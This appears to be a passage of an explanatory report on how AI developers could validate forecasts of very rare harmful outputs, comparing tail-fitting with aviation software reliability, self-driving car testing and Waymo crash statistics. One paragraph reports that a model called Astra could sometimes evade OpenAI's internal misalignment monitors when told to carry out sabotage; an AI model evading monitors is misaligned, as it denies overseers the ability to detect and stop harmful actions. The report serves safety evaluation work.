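If a rollout to 1% of traffic produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on expected failures across the full deployment is about 300, regardless of the deployment's size n. The limit falls to 30 after a clean rollout to 10% of traffic and to 6 after a clean rollout to half. If the true failure rate is one in a billion and the deployment will handle one billion queries, a 1% rollout has a 99% chance of passing without a failure, and the remaining 990 million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The rollout can reveal the problem only through a failure,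 which is the harm the developer wanted to prevent.

### Watching the worst query during deployment

A developer can get a warning before a failure happens by monitoring elicitation probabilities as well as actual failures. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the largest elicitation probability seen so far and using the fitted line to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

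Suppose the developer in the worked example wants to intervene before any query reaches a p of 0.1. After a million queries, the highest p is 0.066, as forecast. The line reaches 0.1 at about 3.6 million queries, so the developer has about 2.6 million queries left, or roughly five days at 500,000 a day. If the highest p reaches 0.09 a day later, the developer can refit the line and act sooner.

Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts made this way would be less vulnerable to distribution shift, because the data come from the model's actual users. The developer could also check whether the top scores have reached the straight part of the tail. Jones and colleagues present the idea as an extension of their method and don't test it.

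The warning depends on risk rising gradually. A hidden failure mode could raise the largest p from 0.07 to 0.9 in a single query, and that query may already have caused severe harm. A new jailbreak that spreads quickly would also leave little time to respond. Tracking only the maximum would miss a rise in the number of moderately risky queries, which can increase aggregate risk without raising the maximum.

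Estimating p for every live query would also take a lot of computing power. Generating 100 extra responses per query would take about 100 times as much as serving the users. The developer would probably have to use a score that takes less computation here too.

OpenAI monitors behaviour instead of elicitation probabilities. It checks all use of Astra that involves tools for signs of misalignment, and the internal version of the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. This monitoring can limit the damage from a failure that has begun, and its records can improve the next forecast. But in OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, so a low count of flagged failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is low.

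## Have other fields managed to validate estimates like this?

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The requirement they quote most often for a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In 1993, two pairs of researchers concluded that nobody could show before release that life-critical software was that reliable.

The figure of one failure per billion hours follows from the scale of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft flies about nine hours a day, the fleet flies 100 million hours. At that failure rate, a single system still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe across the fleet, and each aircraft has many systems.

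### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a program whose chance of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A program that only just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running ten copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testing budgets rarely cover more than ten. A single failure is also very weak evidence about the rate. By the rule of three, a tester who wanted 95% confidence that the program meets the requirement would need to run it for three times as long without a failure.

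Language models escape part of this difficulty. Butler and Finelli give the expected length of the test as

$$D\approx\frac{R\,K\,t}{P},$$

where K is the number of inputs the program receives in an hour, t is the length of the flight in hours, R is the time it takes to test one input and P is the permitted chance of failure per flight. With R at a tenth of a second, a flight computer that takes ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years. A system that took one input a day would need only 1.3 years. Nobody can slow a flight computer down to one input a day, but a developer can test thousands of copies of a language model at once. ChatGPT was already handling billions of messages a day in 2025, so the computing power to run a billion test queries clearly exists.

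The developer would still have to grade the responses. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether outputs are correct often makes a test much slower than normal operation, and they were writing about programs that can be checked against a specification.

The test queries would also have to represent those the model will receive after release. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A developer would have the same problem using a billion synthetic queries to predict how often a model will fail in deployment.

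### Extending a straight line

Software engineers have also tried extrapolation. They run a program until it fails, fix the bug, run the program again, and record how the failure rate falls with each fix. A reliability growth model extends this trend to predict the failure rate after later fixes.

Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. For one of the programs, the data were:

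| Bugs removed | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

A straight line fits the logarithms of these probabilities fairly well, with a correlation of −0.91. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour flight requirement means a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line falls below that level once the engineers have removed 23 bugs.

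They have already found six bugs, but the line also predicts that the 23rd will appear so rarely that finding it alone would take an average of 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. So even if the line is exactly right, nobody can make the fixes needed to bring the program to the required level.

The line may well be wrong, because it has to hold over more than 11 powers of ten. Much of its slope comes from the first two fixes, which cut the failure probability from 98% to 0.26%. A line through only the last four points falls far more slowly and reaches the target after about 68 bugs.

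Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows. Engineers find and fix the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and each remaining bug is harder to find and matters less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. These bugs resemble hidden failure modes. A tester is very unlikely to meet any particular one, but if a product has many of them and thousands of users, users will regularly run into them.

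Fixing a bug can create a new one. Most reliability growth models assume that fixes work, or that the bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini argue that these assumptions aren't good enough for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

The problem is probably worse for language models, because retraining can make some queries riskier while fixing others, as Schwarzer and Niekum found. A long record without failures for the old version is therefore only partial evidence about the new one.

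### Multiplying safeguards

Another approach is to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts. Several teams write separate versions of the same program, and the system goes with the majority. With three versions that each fail on an input with probability p, the system fails if at least two of them fail together. If they fail independently, the probability of that is

$$3p^2-2p^3\approx 3p^2.$$

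If p is one in a million, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, but a tester can measure p in about two weeks.

The calculation depends entirely on the assumption that the program versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that, without this assumption, the chance of a system failure in any given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They saw far more joint failures than independent failures would produce, and other researchers later confirmed the result.

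Part of the reason is that different teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give a deeper reason, which applies even when the versions are developed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

A long test can easily miss this dependence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours, but they actually fail together once in ten million. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If the tester then assumed independence, the estimated failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

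The same problem arises when a developer puts a filter behind a language model. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one query in 10,000, and the filter misses one harmful answer in 100,000. The developer can check each rate separately with a few hundred thousand tests, but multiplying them to get one failure in a billion is valid only if the filter's miss rate holds for the harmful answers this model actually gives. If the model tends to fail on requests in an obscure language, and the filter also handles that language badly, the filter will miss a much larger share of the model's harmful answers.

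To measure the right miss rate, the developer needs about 300,000 of the model's own failures with no misses. At one failure in 10,000 queries, collecting them takes three billion queries, as many as a direct test of the whole system. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about programs that vote on an output, where measuring the rate of joint failures is as hard as the original problem. A developer could use importance sampling with an altered model to produce the failures in fewer queries, but the sample would cover only the kinds of failure that the altered model produces.

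Butler and Finelli conclude more generally that experiments on joint failures can show that a model of failure is wrong at rates engineers can observe, but not that it is right at rates they can't observe. Intermediate-scale tests of the Gumbel-tail method have the same limitation.

### Certification without a number

Airliners fly with complex software anyway, so regulators must accept some other kind of evidence. The industry's guidance on certifying airborne software, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, sets no numerical limit on software errors. Its writers looked for a way to set one but decided that no available method gave trustworthy enough results, so they described good engineering practice and documentation instead. The requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours also did not cover software faults.

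Littlewood and Strigini are uneasy about this because, as they read it, the regulators need a very low probability of failure, know that nobody can demonstrate it, and therefore certify the software by a method that falls short. They don't conclude that airliners should do without software. Computers can protect an aircraft against some pilot errors, for example, and a fair risk analysis would count that benefit. But they want the analysis to use demonstrated reliability rather than the reliability the design calls for.

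Later standards haven't solved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The British nuclear industry was more cautious. Under the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, safety analysts could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Anyone who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. A simple mechanical device is much less likely than a second program to fail in the same situations as the original software.

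An AI developer could adopt a similar cap. With a cap of one failure in 10,000 queries, the developer would have to assume 100,000 failures in a billion queries, even if a forecast put the rate far lower. It therefore could not rely on the model alone to prevent a serious harm.

Very reliable software is still possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which had to be out of service for no more than three minutes a year and reportedly met this target until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were by running a great many of them for years. The outage shows that a long good record doesn't rule out a large failure.

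### How far would a self-driving car have to drive?

Human drivers are a natural standard for judging self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how many miles of test driving it would take to show that the cars are at least as safe. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

Kalra and Paddock started with the most favourable case, in which the cars never fail. By the rule of three, the cars would then have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is low enough.

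If the cars do sometimes fail, a tester who wants to measure the failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence has to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, however long that takes. To show that the cars are better than human drivers, the tester needs enough miles to distinguish two failure rates that may be close together.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
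|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for humans, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance that the test will fail to show a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the figure for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles.

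A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by driving them before release, and perhaps not by any other method. They recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators could revise as results came in.

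Even these distances are underestimates. The car changes during a test that lasts for years, so the early miles may not apply to the current version. The death rate for human drivers changes too. In the United States it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure.

### What the robotaxis have shown

Ten years later, robotaxi companies have driven some of those miles while carrying passengers. Most of the published evidence concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

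In 2024, Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a later comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, over about 50 million miles. In June, Waymo (2026) published results for 220 million miles, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) covers an update to 271 million. The table shows how much lower Waymo's crash rates were than human drivers'.

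| Driverless miles | Police-reported crashes | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 55% lower | 80% lower | not given |
| About 50 million | 68% lower | 81% lower | not given |
| 220 million | not given | 82% lower | 94% lower |
| 271 million | not given | 82% lower | 95% lower |

The figure for injury crashes has barely changed while the distance driven has grown 38-fold. The larger totals probably include most of the earlier miles, and the researchers didn't all use the same human benchmark, so the four results are not independent. Still, the estimate from 7.1 million miles remained about right as Waymo added new cities and airport trips.

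The evidence on serious injuries is newer but already strong. Waymo estimates that over 220 million miles its cars had 47 fewer serious or fatal crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. If the benchmark of 50 is right, chance variation in a count of three would put the true reduction between 82% and 99%.

In smaller samples, a clean record can be due to chance. Waymo reports that its cars had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2. Human drivers would also have a 30% chance of having none, so this result is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes. The reductions in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta are more convincing because those crashes happen often enough to compare.

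Death rates are harder to validate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would have almost reached the shortest distance in Kalra and Paddock's table. It would need 435 million miles to show the same thing after one death, and about 580 million after two. Waymo's headline figures combine fatal crashes with serious injuries, so they don't show whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers.

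Waymo may not need centuries to show that its cars have a lower death rate than the national one, though. They now drive more than four million miles a week. If their death rate is really 90% lower, 435 million miles would give a 92% chance of showing that it is lower, and the fleet should reach that total in 2027. If it is only 20% lower, showing this would take more than 50 years at the fleet's current pace.

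Critics object, among other things, that the comparisons set Waymo's new cars against a human fleet that includes old vehicles without automatic braking. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses this. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles.

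Other objections are stronger. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the national death rate is a rough benchmark at best. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined figures can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

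Counting crashes also takes judgement. Companies have to report minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the IIHS researchers went through 736 reports and decided which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% qualified. A different standard would have changed the result, much as a stricter or looser grader changes a language model's measured failure rate. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish comparable mileage.

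The robotaxi record is the best example here of a checkable estimate, but it was checked only after release. This was acceptable because a car crash harms a limited number of people, and human drivers already cause so many deaths that a robotaxi can be worth having even if it is far from perfect. Neither reason applies to an AI developer worried about a single disastrous answer.

Crashes also range from scratches to deaths, so researchers could learn from the mild ones first. But the mild ones were a poor guide to the size of the effect on serious ones. Applying the 55% reduction in police-reported crashes at 7.1 million miles to serious crashes would have predicted roughly eight times as many serious crashes as the later figures show. That error was on the cautious side, but a developer who estimates the risk of weapons instructions from the rate of rude replies could underestimate it.

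### Which supports does a language model have?

Engineers trust some extrapolations beyond what they have tested, often with good reason. According to Littlewood and Strigini, they gain this confidence by working from a well-understood theory, building the product to withstand more stress than it will meet, debugging prototypes, and changing as little as possible from one design to the next. If a beam holds 20 tonnes in a test, an engineer can be fairly sure that an identical beam will hold 10 tonnes, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load.

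Such arguments work only if engineers can measure the stress on a system and the system responds to it smoothly. According to Littlewood and Strigini, software normally meets neither condition. A program can handle a million inputs correctly, then fail without warning on the next one because of an odd combination of values. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests and found that language models can be similarly erratic.

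Language model developers have one advantage over the engineers of 1993, who could see only whether a program had passed or failed. A developer can measure the elicitation probability, p, which shows how close the model came to failing. For repeated, independent attempts at a single request, p and the number of attempts determine the chance of a failure. The 1993 results therefore don't show that tail-fitting must fail. But a forecast of the worst query depends on how p varies from one query to another, and no comparable theory describes that variation. Measuring p on one set of queries also gives no warning of a separate weakness that those queries don't trigger.

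Reliability data for separate components could help if the components interacted in simple ways. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few components interact and the interactions are simple to model. A language model has billions of interacting parameters, and nobody can test a few of them separately and calculate how often the whole model will give a harmful answer. The parts around the model, such as filters and access controls, are easier to separate, but their joint failures are still hard to measure.

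A good track record is useful but limited. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n. For someone with no earlier opinion about the method, the chance that the next product will also be reliable enough is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten successes, there is still an 8% chance of a failure, which is far too high for a catastrophic risk. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how alike two programs are. Developers of language models have the same difficulty, especially when a new model can do things that its predecessors could not. They also lack the ten successes, because nobody has shown that any earlier model's rate of very rare failures was acceptable.

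Engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets a formal specification, instead of relying on statistics. But the proof covers only the specification, which may omit something that matters in the real world, and the proof itself may contain a mistake. For a language model, the main obstacle is writing the specification. It would have to define a harmful answer precisely enough for a proof, and even careful human graders can disagree about particular cases.

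A developer with a good track record, a long clean test and a sound design should be more confident than a developer with only one of these. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the gain from combining them is modest, because each piece of evidence falls short by several powers of ten.

They see more promise in avoiding the need for such extreme reliability. An AI developer can do this by reducing n. Suppose the developer offers a model's most dangerous capabilities only to 1,000 vetted users, who send 1,000 queries each. That makes a million queries instead of a billion. If the model then got through a test of 30 million representative queries without a failure, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures is at most 0.1, without relying on a fitted line. The test would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. To help make the test queries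 representative, the developer could first ask the vetted users how they plan to use the model.

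## What uncertainty should accompany the forecast?

A developer who can't limit a model to a million queries from vetted users still needs the fitted line, but Jones and colleagues left estimates of its uncertainty to later work. In the worked example, the line gives a p of 33% for the worst query in a billion, with no range around it. Existing statistical methods can provide one.

### How uncertain is the slope?

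The fitted β, which sets the slope of the line, is 0.13, but even the best unbiased estimate from ten scores is typically off by about a third. If the one-in-1,000 level is right, the one-in-a-billion level would be 13% instead of 33% if the true β is a third lower, and 55% if it is a third higher. This range covers one standard error on either side of the fitted β, so the true level would fall outside it in roughly one evaluation in three.

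Least squares uses the ten scores inefficiently because it gives them equal weight, although the top score varies far more from one evaluation to the next than the tenth does. The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the β that makes the observed scores most probable. On an exponential tail, this means subtracting the tenth-highest score from each of the nine above it and averaging the differences. That estimate has a standard deviation of a third of β. For least squares, a first-order calculation gives a standard deviation of about half of β, and the rank term also biases the estimate upward. In the worked example, maximum likelihood gives a β of 0.115 and lowers the forecast from 33% to 24%.

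### From a slope to a range

Several methods turn this scatter into a 95% range, and their results differ. The simplest, the delta method, gives a range that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the forecast score, which is 1% to 65% in the example. It tends to put the upper limit too low because the range is symmetric on the score scale, while the uncertainty is greater on the upper side. Ten scores could fairly easily come from a tail whose β is twice the estimate, but hardly from one whose β is close to zero.

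Profile likelihood works better. For each candidate value of the one-in-a-billion level, the developer finds the best-fitting tail that gives that value. The range includes the candidate if the ten scores are at least about 15% as probable under that tail as under the best-fitting tail overall. The resulting range is 4% to 82%.

A bootstrap draws many artificial evaluation sets from the real one, with replacement, refits the line to each and measures how much the forecasts vary. It needs no formulas, but it is unreliable for maxima. The riskiest query turns up in about 63% of the artificial sets, so most of them have the same highest score, and none can have a higher one. A fresh set of queries would usually have a different highest score, which could be higher. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) proves that the ordinary bootstrap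 fails when the largest observation is used to estimate a distribution's upper limit, and that it works if each artificial set is much smaller than the original. *moonboot* (2024), which describes software for the smaller-set method, uses the same estimate as a test case.

The ordinary bootstrap fails for the maximum itself, but it works for some other estimates based on extreme values. *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (Bücher and Staud, 2024) shows that it is consistent (right in large enough samples) for estimates based on the highest value in each of many separate blocks. A developer with 100,000 scores could split them into 100 blocks of 1,000 and resample the 100 maxima. With only 1,000 scores, the blocks would be too few or too small.

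A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior on β, updates it with the ten scores and averages over every β that remains plausible. If the prior treats each order of magnitude of β as equally likely, the 95% range is 4% to 85%.

Good evidence supports averaging in this way instead of plugging in the best estimate. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), a paper on the severity of ocean storms, simulated 50-year records and used them to forecast the largest value in periods of 100 to 100,000 years. Forecasts from the best estimate alone were too narrow and gave very large values too little probability. The averaged, Bayesian forecasts did much better, with relatively small errors in their stated probabilities.

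### The deployment and the measurements

All these ranges are for Q(n), and the worst query in a particular deployment will be somewhat above or below it. Including that variation in the Bayesian analysis changes the range from 4%–85% to about 5%–88%. The change is small because, over this distance, the error in the slope is about four times as large as the chance variation in which queries arrive. In a forecast for 10,000 queries, the two are nearly equal.

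A developer who doesn't want to choose a prior can combine the two errors with a rule that Pasche, Lam and Engelke prove for a single new observation in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025). The same reasoning covers the worst query. To get a limit that holds 95% of the time, the developer takes the level that the worst query exceeds in only 2.5% of deployments, then uses an upper confidence limit for that level that is too low in only 2.5% of evaluations. In practice, the developer reads the line at 40 times the planned number of queries with a pessimistic β, which gives a limit of 94% in the example.

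The ten scores are also estimates. Suppose a model has a p of exactly 1% on every query, and a developer samples 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries. Most queries will show at most two harmful responses, but by luck about three will show five or more, and many more will show four. A typical top ten would be three queries with a measured p of 5% and seven with 4%. Extending the Gumbel-tail line through those points gives a forecast p of 26% for the worst query in a billion, although its true p is 1%.

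The developer can avoid most of this error by drawing fresh responses for the top queries and using only those in the fit, so that lucky counts don't carry over. Very small probabilities still take many responses to measure precisely. The tenth-highest p in the worked example is 0.00012, and measuring it to within 10% would take more than 800,000 responses to that one query. But measuring it to within 30% would take about a ninth as many, and an error of that size moves the score by only 0.03, a quarter of β.

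### Letting the shape vary

Every range so far assumes that the tail shape ξ is 0. Regions without data contain no information, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) stress in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, so any guarantee there requires an added assumption. Assuming that ξ is exactly 0 is much stronger than assuming that some generalized Pareto tail fits, which is fairly mild. An interval that assumes ξ is 0 leaves out the error that arises if ξ has another value.

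Ten scores are too few to estimate ξ reliably along with β. The standard error of ξ would be about 0.3, and moving ξ by that much would change the billion-query forecast to 1% in one direction and to nearly 100% in the other.

Model averaging is a compromise in which the developer weights a few plausible values of the shape parameter ξ, computes the forecast under each and combines the results. The table shows 95% ranges for Q(n) from the Bayesian analysis, first with ξ fixed at 0 and then with equal weights on −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

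| Queries n | Shape fixed at 0 | Averaged over three shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% to 6% | 0.1% to 7% |
| 1 million | 0.7% to 41% | 0.4% to 64% |
| 1 billion | 4% to 85% | 1% to over 99% |

At 10,000 queries, it barely matters whether the shape is fixed or averaged over. At a billion, the range with the shape averaged over covers almost every value that p can take. A release decision may depend more on whether p exceeds a threshold than on the range. The chance that the worst query in a billion has a p above 50% is about 24% with the shape fixed and about 40% with it averaged over.

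The ten scores provide almost no evidence for choosing the weights. If the developer fits each of the three shapes as well as possible, the scores are less than 1.5 times as probable under the best shape as under the worst. The developer therefore has to choose the weights by judgement, but could base that judgement on large tests of earlier models. If those tests had all found shapes between −0.05 and 0.05, the developer could put most of the weight there and report a narrower range.

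Pasche and colleagues tested intervals that don't fix the tail's shape in advance. They simulated heavy-tailed data in sets of 1,000 to about 10,000 observations, fitted the top 5% and aimed for limits that new observations would exceed as rarely as once in 100,000. Plugging in the best estimate gave limits that were too low, especially with the small sets. When the underlying predictions were perfect, profile likelihood met its target in every setting, while the bootstrap and the delta method fell slightly short for the rarest events. But with 1,000 observations and the most extreme target, the profile calculation had numerical problems in 85% of runs. They still recommend profile likelihood, with the bootstrap as a fallback.

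They also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern one day ahead, using ten years of data to set the limits and 38 years to check them. The limits held at every confidence level where their method differed from the standard one. The highest was 99.99%, at which they expected only 1.4 days to exceed the limit. This is encouraging for intervals of this kind, but the simulations extrapolated by a factor of at most 100 from at least 50 scores, whereas the forecast for a billion queries extrapolates by a factor of a million from ten scores.

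### What can be said without assuming a tail?

Some statements need no model of the tail. Suppose the evaluation and deployment queries are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The worst of all m + n queries is then equally likely to be any one of them, so it falls among the deployment queries with probability

$$\frac{n}{m+n}.$$

With 1,000 evaluation queries and 100,000 in deployment, there is a 99% chance that deployment will bring a query worse than any in the test, but the formula doesn't estimate how much worse.

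Conformal prediction, a popular way to put guaranteed limits around machine learning forecasts, uses the same reasoning. The highest of 1,000 evaluation scores is an upper limit on the score of one new query, with a confidence of 1,000 in 1,001. For any higher confidence, the standard method returns an infinite limit, which for an elicitation probability means 100%.

The highest score among m evaluation queries exceeds the scores of all n deployment queries with probability m/(m + n). Using it as a 95% upper limit on the worst deployment score therefore requires at least 19 times as many evaluation queries as deployment queries. A deployment of a billion queries would need at least 19 billion evaluation queries. Schwarzer and Niekum treat conformal methods as a complement to tail-fitting because conformal guarantees hold only at the scale of the calibration data. These guarantees are also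 averages over many possible evaluation sets, so the limit from a particular set may hold with lower probability.

The developer can still make a weaker claim by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.3% of deployment queries will have a p above 0.00125, the highest value in the evaluation. In a billion queries, up to three million could exceed that value, and the rule doesn't limit by how much.

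### If the method itself is wrong

Averaging over shapes covers only the ways of being wrong that the developer thought to include. The evaluation set may lack a hidden failure mode, attackers may search instead of drawing queries at random, or the code may contain a bug. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, errors of this kind can matter more than the calculated figure. A calculation gives the probability c of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If the argument has a probability f of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability h of happening when it is, the full probability is

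$$(1-f)\,c+f\,h.$$

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total chance of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

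Now suppose that a developer uses a fitted tail to forecast a one-in-a-million chance of some disastrous answer across the whole deployment. The developer thinks the method has a 1% chance of failing badly and that, if it does, the disaster has a 10% chance of happening. The full probability is then

$$0.99\times 10^{-6}+0.01\times 0.1\approx 0.001.$$

The total risk is one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If better data lowered the forecast to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a thousand.

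Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had mistakes. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. An influential safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps, and its calculated risk was less than two in a billion a year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw in that analysis. The collider had been running for five years before other researchers noticed a gap in the argument.

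Ord and colleagues sort the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. For the Gumbel-tail method, the theory is the mathematics of extremes, which is solid. The model is the weak part, since it assumes a straight tail and the same source of queries before and after release. As for calculation, the misprinted formula in Jones and colleagues' paper shows how easily a sign can go wrong. (Ord and colleagues mention that the collider analysis also misstated its probabilities in some versions.)

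When a forecast is one in a million, doubt about the argument behind it raises the overall estimate, because almost any other value is higher. If the forecast were near 50%, doubt could just as well lower the estimate as raise it.

A more serious problem is that the 1% and the 10% are guesses. A developer who changed the 10% to 1% would get one in 10,000 instead. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement are normal in risk management. When a decision has to be made, there may be nothing better to use. Leaving out the second term would be a worse guess, because it sets the chance that the method is flawed to zero.

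The developer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk, as Ord and colleagues do for the Large Hadron Collider. If the acceptable risk is one in a million, and the disaster has a 10% chance of happening when the forecasting method fails, then the method must fail less than once in 100,000 uses. More than a quarter of Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten, at scales far smaller than a real deployment. Not every such miss would be a dangerous failure, but that record cannot support a claim that the method fails less than once in 100,000 uses.

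Adding a second, independent method lowers the total risk. If two methods each had a 1% chance of failing and their failures were unrelated, both would fail together one time in 10,000, and the total risk in the example would fall to about one in 100,000. Tail-fitting and subset simulation are far from independent, because both give wrong answers if the evaluation queries don't resemble real ones.

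### Conservative Bayesian inference

If a developer has only pass-or-fail results, or doesn't trust the tail, the failure rate they estimate after a test with no failures depends heavily on the prior, and few people can defend a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for self-driving cars called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic estimate.

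Suppose the developer is 90% confident, before testing, that the failure rate is no more than one in a billion, and wants to claim that it is no more than one in a million. With no failures in m tests, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in a billion and the other 10% just above one in a million. The confidence in the claim is then

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-9})^m}{0.9\,(1-10^{-9})^m+0.1\,(1-10^{-6})^m}.$$

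After 1,000 clean tests, the developer's confidence is 90.01%, almost unchanged by the testing. Reaching 99% would take 2.4 million clean tests, compared with 4.6 million under a uniform prior. The developer's prior belief therefore roughly halves the number of tests needed, if the developer can justify it.

The method can also give a worst-case probability of no failures in future use, which Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive for any number of uses in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The same 90% belief that the failure rate is at most one in a billion guarantees only a 33% chance of no failures over a billion queries, even after 1,000 clean tests. In the worst case, the 90% lies at a rate of exactly one in a billion, which would give a clean deployment 37% of the time. The other 10% could lie at a rate such as one in ten million.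 A system with that rate would almost always pass 1,000 tests but almost never get through a billion queries without a failure.

An example from Salako and Muhammad shows how much a convenient prior can reduce the testing required without anyone noticing. Starting from a uniform prior, an assessor would need 4,602 clean tests to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses would succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gave to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and let the rest of the prior vary. The requirement rose about tenfold, to 46,861 tests, entirely because they no longer assumed the uniform prior's smooth shape.

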